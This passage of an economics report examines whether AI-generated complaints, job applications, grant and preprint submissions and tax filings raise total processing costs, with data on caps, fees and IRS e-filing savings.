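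These figures do not show that AI produced the original volume. In its response to a regulator's review, however, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimates from a small sample that AI contributed to as many as 35 percent of replies to its initial assessments. Representatives have also sent it replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. A charge per case does not limit the length of a reply. The service also says that AI helps some vulnerable people explain their complaints clearly.

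Complaints about English councils rose by 33 percent in 2025–26, to 27,625, and those about benefits and tax grew fastest. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* attributes the rise to failing services and does not mention AI. However, the ombudsman, Amerdeep Clarke, told Peters that complaints possibly made with AI were increasing. *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*, by PHSO, the ombudsman for the health service and central government, lists AI among the causes of rising demand but calls the full set of causes "insufficiently understood".

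### Telling useful growth from waste

New claims can be worthwhile even when the approval rate falls. Suppose an office approves 6,000 of 10,000 claims one year and 7,500 of 15,000 the next. The approval rate drops from 60 to 50 percent, but 1,500 more people receive something they were owed. The better measure is the number of additional approvals divided by the number of additional claims, here 1,500 out of 5,000, or 30 percent.

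The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received about 6,900 more complaints about councils in 2025–26 than in the previous year, but upheld only 42 more. It upheld 3,707 complaints in 2025–26, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*, and 3,665 in 2024–25, according to its own *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*. The small increase may simply reflect how many cases the staff could handle, since the ombudsman dealt with about 22,000 complaints each year. Until they work through the rest, nobody can tell how many of the new complaints are valid.

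UK central government granted 37 percent of information requests in full, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and refused 32 percent in full, up from 28 percent. It also answered more requests on time, so at least part of both increases probably comes from having fewer requests still waiting for an answer. The rise in requests granted therefore may not mean that the requests were better.

Counting duplicates avoids some of these problems. In early 2026, UK central government refused only 208 of 14,639 resolvable requests as repeated or vexatious (abusive or pointless), about 1.4 percent. That low rate seems inconsistent with a large surge in automated requests, though offices may not recognise duplicates that a chatbot has reworded. Counting requests per person also helps. In Scotland, the 120 AI-generated appeals came from two people, and the commissioner can now hold back appeals from such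 applicants once they have five under investigation, which leaves everyone else free to appeal. This seems much better targeted than a fee, but it would not shorten a 200-page letter. Some councils are considering word limits to deal with long letters.

Approval rates become less reliable if AI makes false claims more convincing. In Brazil, some people have applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. An office could guard against this by closely checking a random sample of approved and rejected claims, and by recording whether the applicants had claimed before.

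### Offices that answer with AI

In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded with AI tools of their own, mostly for a single step. British councils have tested PlanAI, which summarises public comments on local plans, the documents that set out where a council will allow building. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI cut analysis time in the first trial from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Later trials in other areas produced gains of around 90 percent.

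These figures leave out much of the work. Some authorities needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the comments and rerun the tool until the results were usable. Two weeks of full-time work by one officer is about 75 hours, four times what the first trial saved. But the weeks may have included a lot of waiting, and the later consultations may have been larger, so the tool could still have saved time overall. Staff also had to check the summaries, and in Greenwich the tool matched some comments to the wrong policies.

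Summarising suits consultations because the council does not have to decide each comment separately. Each complaint or information request needs its own answer, and there seem to be no published figures on how AI has changed the cost of handling one. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) closed 51 percent of cases within three months in April to June 2026, up from 46 percent a year earlier, while it was introducing AI. But it also had far fewer cases from representatives, so the improvement may have nothing to do with AI.

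If AI cut the A$2,500 cost of handling an information request in Australia by a fifth, a 25 percent rise in requests would cancel the saving. Requests to UK departments rose by almost that much in 2025.

Sarbjit Bakhshi of the London Office of Technology and Innovation told Peters that costs need not rise if councils also use AI agents, but Deborah Evans, who heads the association Lawyers in Local Government, said that using AI to respond doesn't necessarily work. The outcome depends heavily on whether an answer ends the exchange. Amardeep Gill, a lawyer who advises public bodies, already sees "an endless cycle of back and forth" on some complaints. A resident with a chatbot can reply to a council's automated letter as cheaply as the council can send it.

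## Applications for jobs, research grants and publication

An employer with one vacancy hires one person however many apply, whereas a benefit office can in principle pay every valid claim. Like employers, grant agencies and journals have a nearly fixed number of places, because budgets and journal issues grow slowly. More applications can't raise the number accepted. They may help reviewers make a better choice, or they may only add to the work of writing and reading.

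### What a tailored letter used to show

Suppose a shop owner advertises for someone to build a website. One programmer has built several online shops and can write a convincing letter tailored to the job in 10 minutes. Another has never built one and would need an hour to write an equally convincing letter. Both value their time at $30 an hour, so the letter costs the first programmer $5 and the second $30. If a tailored letter raises the chance of getting the job by 10 percentage points, and the job is worth $100 to either of them, the letter is worth $10, so the first programmer writes one and the second sends a standard letter.

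An employer soon learns to prefer tailored letters, even without caring about good writing. A tailored letter is informative only because it takes the wrong applicant more effort to write than it takes the right one. It also shows interest, since somebody applying for 100 jobs can't spend an hour on each.

Now a chatbot writes either letter in seconds. Both programmers send one, and the owner can no longer tell them apart. The first programmer saves $5 but loses the advantage the letter used to give.

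### Evidence from a freelancing platform

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this argument on Freelancer.com, where employers post short tasks and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. They collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023, the platform also gave many paying members a button that writes the proposal, and employers can't see who used it.

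A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18 on nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood the task. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no points for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert measured how much employers valued tailoring by comparing its effect on hiring with that of a lower price.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
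| Applications per job that the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Average time to read the job post and apply | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut that helps as much as a more tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |

(The last two "after" figures cover late March to July 2024. "More tailored" means by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much proposals differ.)

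Before ChatGPT, workers who sent tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but that link had disappeared by 2024. Proposals from the platform's writing tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, so a high score was no longer evidence of the worker's effort.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the total work. Each application took 27 percent less time, but each job received more than twice as many, so applicants together spent about 68 minutes on each job instead of 43. Employers had about 80 percent more text to read in the applications they considered. The share of jobs filled fell slightly, and an application's chance of success fell by 55 percent.

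Whether AI caused a backfire depends on how many of the additional applications it produced. A 36 percent rise in applications would cancel out the time saved per application. Applications per worker rose by only 23 percent, and the rest of the growth came from more workers applying. Applicants as a group saved a little time if AI brought in none of these additional workers, but lost time if it brought in even a third of them. The comparison is also rough because Galdin and Silbert could measure the time spent for only about 70 percent of applications.

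### Who gets the job

Galdin and Silbert estimated how the loss of this signal affects hiring by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removing the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tend to charge more, and without a proposal they could not show that they were worth the higher price.

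Average wages in the simulation fell by 5 percent. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by 1 percent, even though writing had become free.

These effects are simulated, and the real ones were probably smaller in 2024. Tailoring still had more than half of its old value to employers by then, while the simulation assumes it has none. Employers in the simulation also can't adopt new ways of checking applicants. In the data, the rate at which workers completed jobs fell by only about 1 percent. But AI writing has improved a lot since 2024, so proposals may now be less informative than they were in the data.

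Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at how employers on the same platform reacted to the writing tool. They used eight months of data from 2023, covering more than 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring an application and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52 percent, while the link between hearing back and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews, strengthened by 22 percent. Employers with hiring experience reacted most.

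Employers also gave about 36 percent less weight to letters that workers had written without the tool. Careful writers therefore lost some of the benefit of writing well because other people had the tool. Employers' reliance on past work could also make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, which is consistent with employers having found a good substitute for the letter. However, Freelancer.com displays each worker's reviews beside the application, and employers choosing among school leavers have nothing comparable.

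The number of applications did not surge when the tool was introduced. Cui and colleagues suggest this may be because the platform limits how many jobs a worker can apply for, from 6 a month on a free account to 100 on the cheapest plan that includes the tool. The doubling in Galdin and Silbert's figures happened over a longer period, and other causes could have contributed to it.

### When help with writing improves the match

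AI help does not always make applications less useful. Cui and colleagues describe an experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton on a similar platform, in which software mainly corrected job seekers' spelling and grammar. Workers with this help did better at finding work, and their employers were no less satisfied. Mistakes in English had probably led employers to overlook good workers. But only some applicants had the software, and they may have taken some jobs that would otherwise have gone to applicants without it.

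*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by people more.

In another experiment that Cui and colleagues cite, AI help with writing job posts led employers to post more jobs but did not increase the number of matches.

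### More applicants, and costlier ways to choose

In 2025, LinkedIn reported that job applications had risen by 45 percent in a year, according to a *New York Times* article that Cui and colleagues cite. That figure counts applications across the whole site, so it doesn't show how many people competed for each vacancy. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, by an economist, says that employers sometimes have to sort through 250 or more candidates for one job. At two minutes per candidate, sorting takes more than eight hours.

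Employers can replace cover letters with something harder to fake. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin and Silbert suggest alternatives such as live interviews, tests and trial contracts, in which a worker does the first 10 percent of a job before the employer commits to the rest. All of these take employers and applicants more time than a letter did.

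Suppose an employer with 60 applicants used to pick 3 from their letters for half-hour interviews, and now has to interview 10 to find someone as good. The extra interviews take 3.5 hours of the employer's time and 3.5 hours of the applicants'. If AI saves each applicant 24 seconds, as it may have done on Freelancer.com, the 60 applicants save only 24 minutes in total, so hiring takes more time overall. If AI instead saves each applicant nearly an hour on a cover letter, they save nearly 60 hours, and hiring takes less time overall even with the extra interviews. The switch to interviews is therefore most wasteful where applying was already quick, and could save time for jobs with long written applications, at least until the number of applicants grows.

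### The cap on grant applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, has limited each lead researcher to six applications a year since September 2025. NIH explained in its July 2025 notice that some researchers had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, possibly with the help of AI, and that it was concerned such numbers would unfairly strain its review process. Most reviewers are scientists, so reviewing weak proposals takes some of their time away from research.

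The cap works well against extreme cases but does little to reduce the total number of applications. A researcher who would have sent 40 applications can now send only 6, so reviewers have 34 fewer to read. But if 34 other researchers each use AI to write one more application than before, the total is unchanged. NIH acknowledged that few researchers had been sending more than 6 a year.

The cap may also make applications slightly more informative. AI can make proposals so easy to write that the effort no longer discourages researchers from submitting weak ideas. The cap gives them another reason to hold those ideas back, because each submission uses one of six places that could go to something else. This applies only to researchers with more than six ideas to choose from.

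### The limit on papers

arXiv, a website where researchers share papers without waiting for a journal to review them, does not choose a fixed number of winners. Volunteer moderators check that submissions are suitable, and their time is the scarce resource. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of papers submitted each September.

| September | Papers submitted |
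|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 |
| 2024 | 20,569 |
| 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris explains that the effort of writing used to limit how many papers people could submit in practice, but AI has removed that limit. The rule is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from researchers who use AI.

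Submissions then reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have slowed growth. Submissions per day rose by only about 1 percent from September, compared with an average of nearly 3 percent a month over the previous two years. But one month of data is too little to tell, because submissions also vary with the academic calendar.

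The record is less surprising given how loose the limit is. It still allows 24 papers a year, and 21,076 people submitting two papers each would reach October's total. If most of the growth comes from people who now submit one paper instead of none, the limit doesn't affect it. The science blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the limit applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors, so large collaborations can get around it by taking turns.

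Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteers can spare, even though AI lets some researchers get from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the limit of two. This gives submitters a reason to check their work before sending it, but it penalises a productive researcher whose paper a moderator rejects by mistake.

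SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, limited submissions by topic instead. Its director reports that the site turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to ease the pressure on moderators and allow time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026). A topic limit reduces the load more predictably than a limit per person, but it excludes good papers on the topic as well as bad ones.

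### Why a cap can make each submission heavier

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that limiting the number of submissions will lead applicants to make each one longer and more complex. The argument applies to patent offices, courts and academic peer review, where anyone may submit and a person is accountable for the decision.

The reviewers' workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose a journal's reviewers have 1,000 hours a month and receive 500 papers that take two hours each. If the journal caps submissions at 500 but papers get longer until each takes three hours, the reviewers will need 1,500 hours, an increase that isn't visible in the number of submissions.

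Applicants may submit more material even if they aren't trying to evade the rule. A patent with more claims protects more, and a paper with more analyses looks more convincing, so they have always had a reason to add material. The effort of writing used to hold them back, but it does so less for those who use AI. Naito expects slower change in fields such as clinical trials, where much of the work is physical and AI can't generate it.

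Some evidence suggests that applicants shift effort in this way. Naito cites research on the European Patent Office, which introduced higher fees for additional claims in 2008. Applicants then filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. At offices that charged for claims but very little for length, descriptions of inventions grew longer over two decades.

Economics papers grew longer even without a cap. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* cites research showing that annual submissions to the five leading journals nearly doubled between the 1970s and the early 2010s, while the journals published fewer articles. The acceptance rate fell from about 15 to 6 percent, and the average published paper became nearly three times as long. Part of that growth came from journals asking for more checks and revisions. Because competition for places was enough to make papers longer, any future growth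 under a cap would not prove that the cap had caused it.

On a freelancing platform that limits the number of applications, proposals from the writing tool were also longer, averaging 155 words compared with 89 before ChatGPT. An employer can read the extra 66 words in a few seconds, but a patent examiner may have to compare every additional claim with every earlier invention cited.

In Naito's simulations, a cap on the number of submissions keeps the workload within capacity for at least 30 years if the work per submission stays the same. If that work grows by 10 to 40 percent a year, the workload typically exceeds capacity after five years, the same as without a cap. This is partly because Naito assumes that running the cap takes money away from hiring and training reviewers. The case against relying on a cap also depends heavily on how fast the work per submission is growing, and Naito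 has no direct evidence on that.

Like overloaded courts, overloaded reviewers can spend less time on each submission. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents of doubtful validity. Other reviewers use AI to write their reviews. Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference, were written entirely by AI.

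Limiting the length of applications as well as their number is difficult because AI can compress a long argument into fewer pages that take just as long to understand. Naito proposes measuring several features at once and comparing each with what used to be normal in the field. A patent application with twice the usual length, number of claims and number of references would score 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. One with ten times the usual length would score at least 10, however few claims it had. Applications above a threshold would face an extra hurdle before review. Nobody has tested whether such scores correspond to reviewing time, and Naito expects AI to get better at keeping them low.

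Longer papers may be a smaller problem for arXiv than more papers, because its moderators do not review the research in depth. A researcher who combines three thin papers into one to stay within a submission limit may even save the moderators work. But grant panels and journals have to judge the whole argument, so longer submissions use up more of the reviewing time that the limit was meant to save.

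## Tax returns: a case in which automation cut costs

A household files one tax return a year and doesn't compete with other households when it files. If savings on paperwork disappear mainly because people send more of it or compete harder, the savings from automating tax filing should last. The record of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) supports this for the agency's own costs, but it doesn't show that costs fell for taxpayers, who bear most of the total.

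The number of returns stayed nearly fixed. IRS (2010) reports that electronic filing by individuals rose 145 percent in a decade, while the total number of individual returns rose only 8 percent, no faster than the population.

### What the IRS saves

IRS staff open each paper return, check it and type its figures into a computer. An electronic return needs no typing, and automatic checks catch many errors. In 2006, taxpayers or their accountants prepared 60 percent of paper returns on a computer, then printed and mailed them for the IRS to type in again, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

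The share of individual returns filed electronically rose from under 30 percent in 2000 to 89 percent in fiscal 2019 (Tax Policy Center 2020). It reached about 98 percent in the 2026 season (GAO, *2026 Filing Season*, 2026).

| IRS cost per return | Paper | Electronic |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $2.87 | $0.35 |
| 2011 | $3.29 | $0.19 |
| 2023 | $8.65 | $0.23 |

These figures come from the IRS and its auditors, as reported in Don't Mess With Taxes' *IRS saves $3.10 on each e-filed return*, Center for Public Integrity's *IRS could save millions through e-filing* (2011) and MeriTalk's *GAO*. The cost of a paper return tripled in 15 years, while consumer prices rose by about 40 percent. The most likely reason is that the buildings and equipment for handling paper now serve far fewer returns. If so, the IRS saves less than $8.42 when one more person switches to e-filing, because it still pays for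 those buildings and equipment.

The savings were slow to appear for a similar reason. Between 1997 and 2000, the number of individual and business returns filed electronically rose from 23 million to 41 million, but spending on processing rose by 11 percent after inflation. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) gives several reasons. The total number of returns grew, so the number on paper fell by only 7 million. People with simple returns switched first, so the IRS still received nearly as many long forms on paper as before. The IRS also has to staff for the two busiest weeks in April, when it continued to receive about 32 million paper returns. Most people who filed electronically also had to mail in a signature on paper.

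The IRS saved more once it could cut jobs and close buildings. By 2006 it used 36 percent fewer staff to process returns than in 1999, and it estimated that this saved $78 million that year. Between 2003 and 2011 it stopped processing paper at five of its ten centres. *Further Consolidation of Processing Centers Is Underway* (2018), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, puts the saving at about $175 million, mostly on property and management jobs.

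A second round of closures has gone less well. The IRS planned to cut the remaining five centres to two by 2024 and save $266 million over five years. But closing the first, in Cincinnati, cost $56.5 million more than expected, according to FedWeek. The Austin centre was due to stop processing returns in 2024 but was still doing so when auditors visited in April 2025 for GAO's *2025 Tax Filing*.

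Even so, the IRS now spends far less on processing returns than it would if everyone filed on paper. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* (2026) reports that a paper return costs 43 times as much to process as an electronic one. In 2025, 6 of every 100 individual returns came on paper, so 100 returns cost as much as 352 electronic ones (94 + 6 × 43). If all 100 had come on paper, they would have cost as much as 4,300 electronic ones. On these figures, electronic filing has cut processing costs by about 92 percent, or by about 83 percent using the smaller cost difference between paper and electronic returns in 2008. The IRS's unit costs may not fully count the cost of building its computer systems, but including it could hardly reverse the result.

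Later staff cuts are weaker evidence of savings from automation. The whole agency shrank by 22 percent between 2010 and 2019 as its budget fell, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Stretched to Its Breaking Point, the IRS Needs Multiyear, Sustained Funding*, and thousands more employees left in 2025 when the government reduced its workforce. The processing unit ended the 2026 season with 18 percent fewer people than a year earlier. It still processed 98 percent of all returns, the same share as before, because nearly all were electronic. The average processing time for individual paper returns rose from 16 days to 30, partly because some of the IRS's paper-handling systems were not ready in time.

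### The expensive last few percent

In 2025, paper returns accounted for 72 percent of the cost of processing individual returns. The IRS wants contractors to scan the paper it receives and send back the data electronically. Scanning speeds up data entry, but people still have to open the envelopes, prepare the pages and check the results.

In September 2025 the IRS awarded scanning contracts worth $2.3 billion through fiscal 2030, or about $460 million a year. It receives roughly 90 million paper documents a year, including letters. If it spent the full amount and the contractors scanned everything, scanning would cost about $5.10 per document. IRS managers estimate that a paper document costs $3.17 to $9.91 more to process than an electronic one. The IRS could lose money or save a lot, depending on which documents the contractors scan and how much work they leave for its staff.

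Earlier attempts are not encouraging. The IRS spent nearly $61 million on its own scanning system, then was ordered to stop before the system scanned any returns. Contractors scanned only 5 percent of the main paper forms in the 2025 season, partly because new workers couldn't wait four or five weeks for background checks. But in 2026, they scanned nearly all of the 3.7 million business returns the IRS sent them.

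### What taxpayers spend

The IRS's savings are small beside what taxpayers spend. In the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025), the IRS estimates the yearly burden of individual returns:

| | All 170.1 million filers | Per filer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.95 billion hours | 11 hours 27 minutes |
| Value of that time | $42.0 billion | $247 |
| Money spent on software, accountants and so on | $49.8 billion | $293 |
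| Total cost | $91.8 billion | $540 |

The IRS's entire budget, including audits and tax collection, was $12.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The official estimate also values an hour at only about $22. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *2026 Tax Complexity* (2026) uses about $46, which would raise the total to roughly $140 billion.

The 137 million returns that people filed electronically in fiscal 2019 saved the IRS about $345 million, assuming the 2008 cost gap of $2.52 per return. That is about $2 for each of 170 million filers, or less than six minutes of a taxpayer's time at the official rate. The switch to electronic filing would have cancelled the IRS's saving if it had added six minutes of work for the average taxpayer, and would have benefited taxpayers more than ten times as much as the IRS if it had saved them an hour each.

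At first, some taxpayers probably lost money by filing electronically. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1995) found that people paid preparers or transmission services as much as $40 to do so, far more than the IRS saved on each return. But they got their refunds sooner, and part of the fee was profit for the companies rather than a resource cost.

It is hard to tell whether taxpayers' hours have fallen since then. An older IRS estimate, quoted by Don't Mess With Taxes, was 22 hours and about $290 for a Form 1040, the main individual return. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation now gives about 12 hours and $290. These figures suggest a large fall in hours and, after inflation, a fall in cost. But people with simple taxes could once use two shorter forms, so the older figure may cover only people with more complicated taxes.

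The IRS also keeps changing how it makes the estimate. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *Taxpayers Will Spend 7.1 Billion Hours, $464 Billion on Tax Compliance*, the estimated time Americans spend on federal taxes of all kinds fell by 11 percent in one year, mainly because the IRS changed its model. Automation did cut costs for the IRS. Taxpayers may well have saved time over the decades too, but their savings can't be established from the official figures.

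The older estimate does suggest a limit on what tax software could save, because most of the work, as with medical bills, comes before there is anything to send. Keeping records took 10 of the 22 hours, filling in the form took about 4, and sending it took 1. Planning and other tasks took most of the rest. Software that made filling in and sending the form instant would have saved less than a quarter of the time.

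### Whether software made the law more complicated

Software could also have saved less than expected because lawmakers used it as an excuse to complicate the tax code. In *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era*, Zelenak argues that Congress used to spare ordinary taxpayers from difficult calculations because they had to do them by hand, and that this restraint disappeared as software such as TurboTax took over.

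One of Zelenak's two main examples is the phase-out, a rule that shrinks a tax credit as income rises. Suppose a $1,000 credit falls by $50 for every $1,000 of income above $75,000, with any part of $1,000 counted as a full $1,000. Someone who earns $83,400 is $8,400 over the limit, which counts as $9,000, so the credit falls by $450 to $550. One such calculation is easy, but five credits with different limits and definitions of income would take an evening by hand. Software does them all instantly. The other example is the alternative minimum tax, which makes people calculate their tax a second time under different rules and pay the higher amount.

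A writer at the Tax Policy Center once asked a congressional staffer why people would put up with a particularly complicated measure. The staffer smiled and said "Turbo Tax." The writer suspects there is some truth in the idea that software makes people tolerate complexity, but doesn't think anyone can prove it. IEEE Spectrum's *Software Rules Tax Preparation, but at What Cost?* points out that the companies selling the software also gain from complexity, since few people would pay for help with a simple form.

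Congress has also simplified filing. The 2017 tax law raised the standard deduction, a flat amount that people can subtract from their income instead of listing their expenses, and the National Taxpayers Union credits the law with saving hundreds of millions of hours. By then, software had long been the usual way to prepare returns.

Zelenak's kind of complexity also can't explain many of the hours. A computer does a difficult calculation as quickly as an easy one, provided it has the facts. Rules take up people's time when they require new facts. A 2025 law, for example, lets workers deduct the extra part of their overtime pay. Someone who normally earns $20 an hour and gets $30 for overtime can deduct $10 for each overtime hour. The subtraction is trivial, but somebody has to record those hours separately.

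Difficult calculations also push people into buying software or hiring an accountant, and they make it hard to see how an extra day's work would change the tax bill. The official estimate leaves out psychological costs and the cost of poor choices about deductions and credits, according to the Federal Register (2024).

### Returns that the government fills in

When an American has one job and a savings account, her employer and bank report her income to the IRS and send her the same figures. She enters them in her tax software, which sends them to the IRS, and the IRS compares them with the figures it already has. Better software helps her do this faster, but a return pre-filled with those figures removes most of the work.

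In countries with pre-filled returns, employers and banks report to the tax office soon after the year ends, ideally within a month, according to the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The tax office then works out the tax and sends each person a finished return to correct or approve. Denmark and Norway can fill in most of the information (Tax Policy Center, *What are prepopulated tax returns?*). Some Swedes have only had to answer "yes" to a text message (Business Insider, *Taxes in Nordic countries are so simple*).

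In Estonia, filing takes about a minute, and 40 percent of taxpayers needed only one click in 2015, according to a fact-check cited by Econlife. The American figure of 11 hours and 27 minutes isn't comparable, because it includes a year of record-keeping and the returns of people who run businesses. Estonia also has few exemptions or tax brackets, according to SGI's *To what extent do existing tax institutions and procedures minimize compliance and*. This simplicity explains part of the speed. Still, checking a finished return seems unlikely to take longer than preparing one.

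Pre-filling moves some of the work to employers, banks and the tax office. The OECD warns that setting it up takes considerable resources and persistence, but calls the potential benefits enormous. In the United States, the added cost might be modest for wages and interest, which employers and banks already report. Deductions are harder to pre-fill because even if the IRS received a report of every property tax payment, it might not know whether each payment qualified.

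The American saving would therefore come mainly from people with simple taxes. The economist Austan Goolsbee estimated in 2006 that automatic returns could save this group about 225 million hours a year, according to Econlife. That is about 12 percent of the hours that individual returns take today.

Pre-filling can also raise the amount of tax people pay. In 1997, when Sweden still taxed wealth, it began to fill in people's wealth on their returns. Saez and Seim (2025), in *Wealth Tax Enforcement in Sweden*, found that this immediately doubled the number of taxpayers just above the exemption limit and raised the total number of wealth taxpayers by almost 20 percent. The trouble of filing had led some people to pay less tax than they owed, just as it leaves some benefits unclaimed. The extra tax is a transfer to the government.

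The IRS's free Direct File website was a smaller step. People still had to prepare a return, and the main benefit was that they avoided a software company's fee, part of which is a transfer to the company. TIGTA (2025) was reviewing the programme's expansion in September 2025, but the IRS did not offer Direct File in the 2026 season.

### Where AI could help

AI could do the record-keeping that ordinary tax software leaves to people, such as sorting receipts and finding deductible expenses in bank statements. Record-keeping is the largest part of the older 22-hour estimate, so the time saved could be substantial. But a tool that searches for deductions could also find many doubtful ones, much as hospital coding tools find mild anaemia. The IRS would have to check them, so auditing each return would take more work even though the number of returns stayed the same.

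A later OECD assessment says that AI and machine learning increasingly drive tax offices' move to more complete pre-filled returns, and that some countries now fill in the whole return. Audits depend heavily on what data the tax office keeps. In 2007, GAO found that the IRS left some lines of paper returns out of its databases to save on typing, and left out the same lines from electronic returns to avoid treating electronic filers worse. IRS officials estimated that having all the information would bring in $175 million more tax a year through one checking programme, and would lead the IRS to bother fewer people who owed nothing.

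The IRS already uses voice bots on its telephone lines. Automation handled 41 percent of the calls it answered in the 2026 season, up from 34 percent a year earlier. But automated answers rose by only about 300,000, while staff answered about 2 million fewer calls, partly because the IRS had moved employees to answering letters. The average wait for a person rose from 3 to 8 minutes. Five extra minutes on roughly 7 million calls is more than 500,000 hours of taxpayers' time, which the IRS's budget doesn't include.

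## What decides whether the saving survives

The IRS kept its saving because people sent about as many returns as before. In most of the other cases, people sent more documents or put more into each one. The table compares all eight cases. A prize counts as fixed if more paperwork can't make it larger. M marks a measured result, E an estimate, and U a result that nobody seems to have established.

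| Case | Prize fixed? | Opponent? | Who pays for the reading? | Does sending cost anything? | Volume capped? | Is extra volume useful? | Unit cost | Volume | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical billing | No | Insurer | Insurer | Staff time | No | Partly (E) | Down 27% per transaction (E) | Up 25% (E) | Transactions down 9% (E), whole bills U |
| Electronic discovery | Mostly | Other party | Mostly the side that must search | Very little | Loosely, by judges | U | Review hours down 80% in one test (E) | Up, amount U | Roughly quadrupled (E) |
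| AI coding of bills | No | Insurer | Insurer | Software and staff time | Claims yes, diagnoses barely | Partly (E) | Probably down, amount U | More diagnoses per stay (M) | U, but payments up (E) |
| Prior authorization | Mostly | Insurer | Insurer | Staff time | No | Often (E) | U | Requests per member flat to 2024 (M) | U |
| Lawsuits without lawyers | Mostly | Defendant | Court and defendant | $405 in US federal court, unless waived | No | Partly (E) | Probably down, amount U | Up 79% (M) | Probably up (E) |
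| Public offices | Varies | Usually none | The office | Usually only time | Rarely | Often for benefits (E), otherwise U | U | UK information requests up 21% (M) | U |
| Job applications | Yes | Other applicants | Employer | Usually only time | Sometimes | Little (E) | Time down 27% (M) | More than doubled per job (M) | Applicants' time per job up (E) |
| Tax returns | Mostly | None | IRS | Time, often a fee | One a year | Not applicable | Down 97% for the IRS (E) | Up 8% in a decade (M) | IRS down (E), taxpayers U |

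Total cost is the most important measure, but the evidence on it is the weakest. Nobody has measured what senders and readers together spend in any of the five cases where AI is now used. The clearest savings, on tax returns and medical transactions, began before generative AI. The tax figure leaves out the larger cost of taxpayers' own time, and the medical figure leaves out the larger cost of preparing a bill.

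### The pattern and its exceptions

Savings lasted best where something other than the effort of paperwork limited how much people could send, as with tax returns. Cui and colleagues suspect that Freelancer.com's limits on applications prevented a surge in applications when the writing tool arrived. Volume grew most where sending took little effort, no firm limit applied and somebody else paid for the reading.

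This growth can happen without an opponent, as it did with information requests. Rivalry seems to matter more for the effort that goes into each document. For example, Shah and Levy found more docket entries per case even when both sides had lawyers. But the distinction is imperfect, because information requests written with AI are also longer.

Medical transactions fit the pattern poorly. They have no cap, and providers and insurers have opposing interests, yet spending on them fell between the 2023 and 2025 surveys. The most likely reason is that insurers' computers read most of these messages, so an additional coverage check costs both sides very little. Prior authorization doesn't fit well either. Requests per member stayed flat through 2024, probably because a doctor has to order a treatment before anyone can request approval. A cap on the number of documents can also fail, as in hospital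 coding, where a hospital still sends one claim per stay but can list more diagnoses on it.

Eight cases are too few to establish which feature matters most. The number of tax returns is capped, filers have no rivals, and the tax agency automated early. Any of these might account for the saving. Several of the other cases attracted attention because volume had risen, so volume probably rises less often than these cases suggest.

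### Which part of the cost each remedy changes

A remedy has to lower the number of documents or the cost of sending or reading each one. In the filing example, AI raised the total cost to $180,000 because people sent 2,000 filings, each costing them $40 and the office $50. The next table applies different remedies to this example, assuming that senders keep responding to cost as they did when their cost per filing fell from $100 to $40.

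| Remedy | What it changes | Filings | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2,000 | $180,000 |
| Fee of $50 per filing | Number | about 1,080 | $97,000 |
| Cap of 1,500 filings | Number | 1,500 | $135,000 |
| Length limit that halves the reading | Reader's cost | 2,000 | $130,000 |
| Common standard that saves each side $10 | Both costs | about 2,490 | $174,000 |
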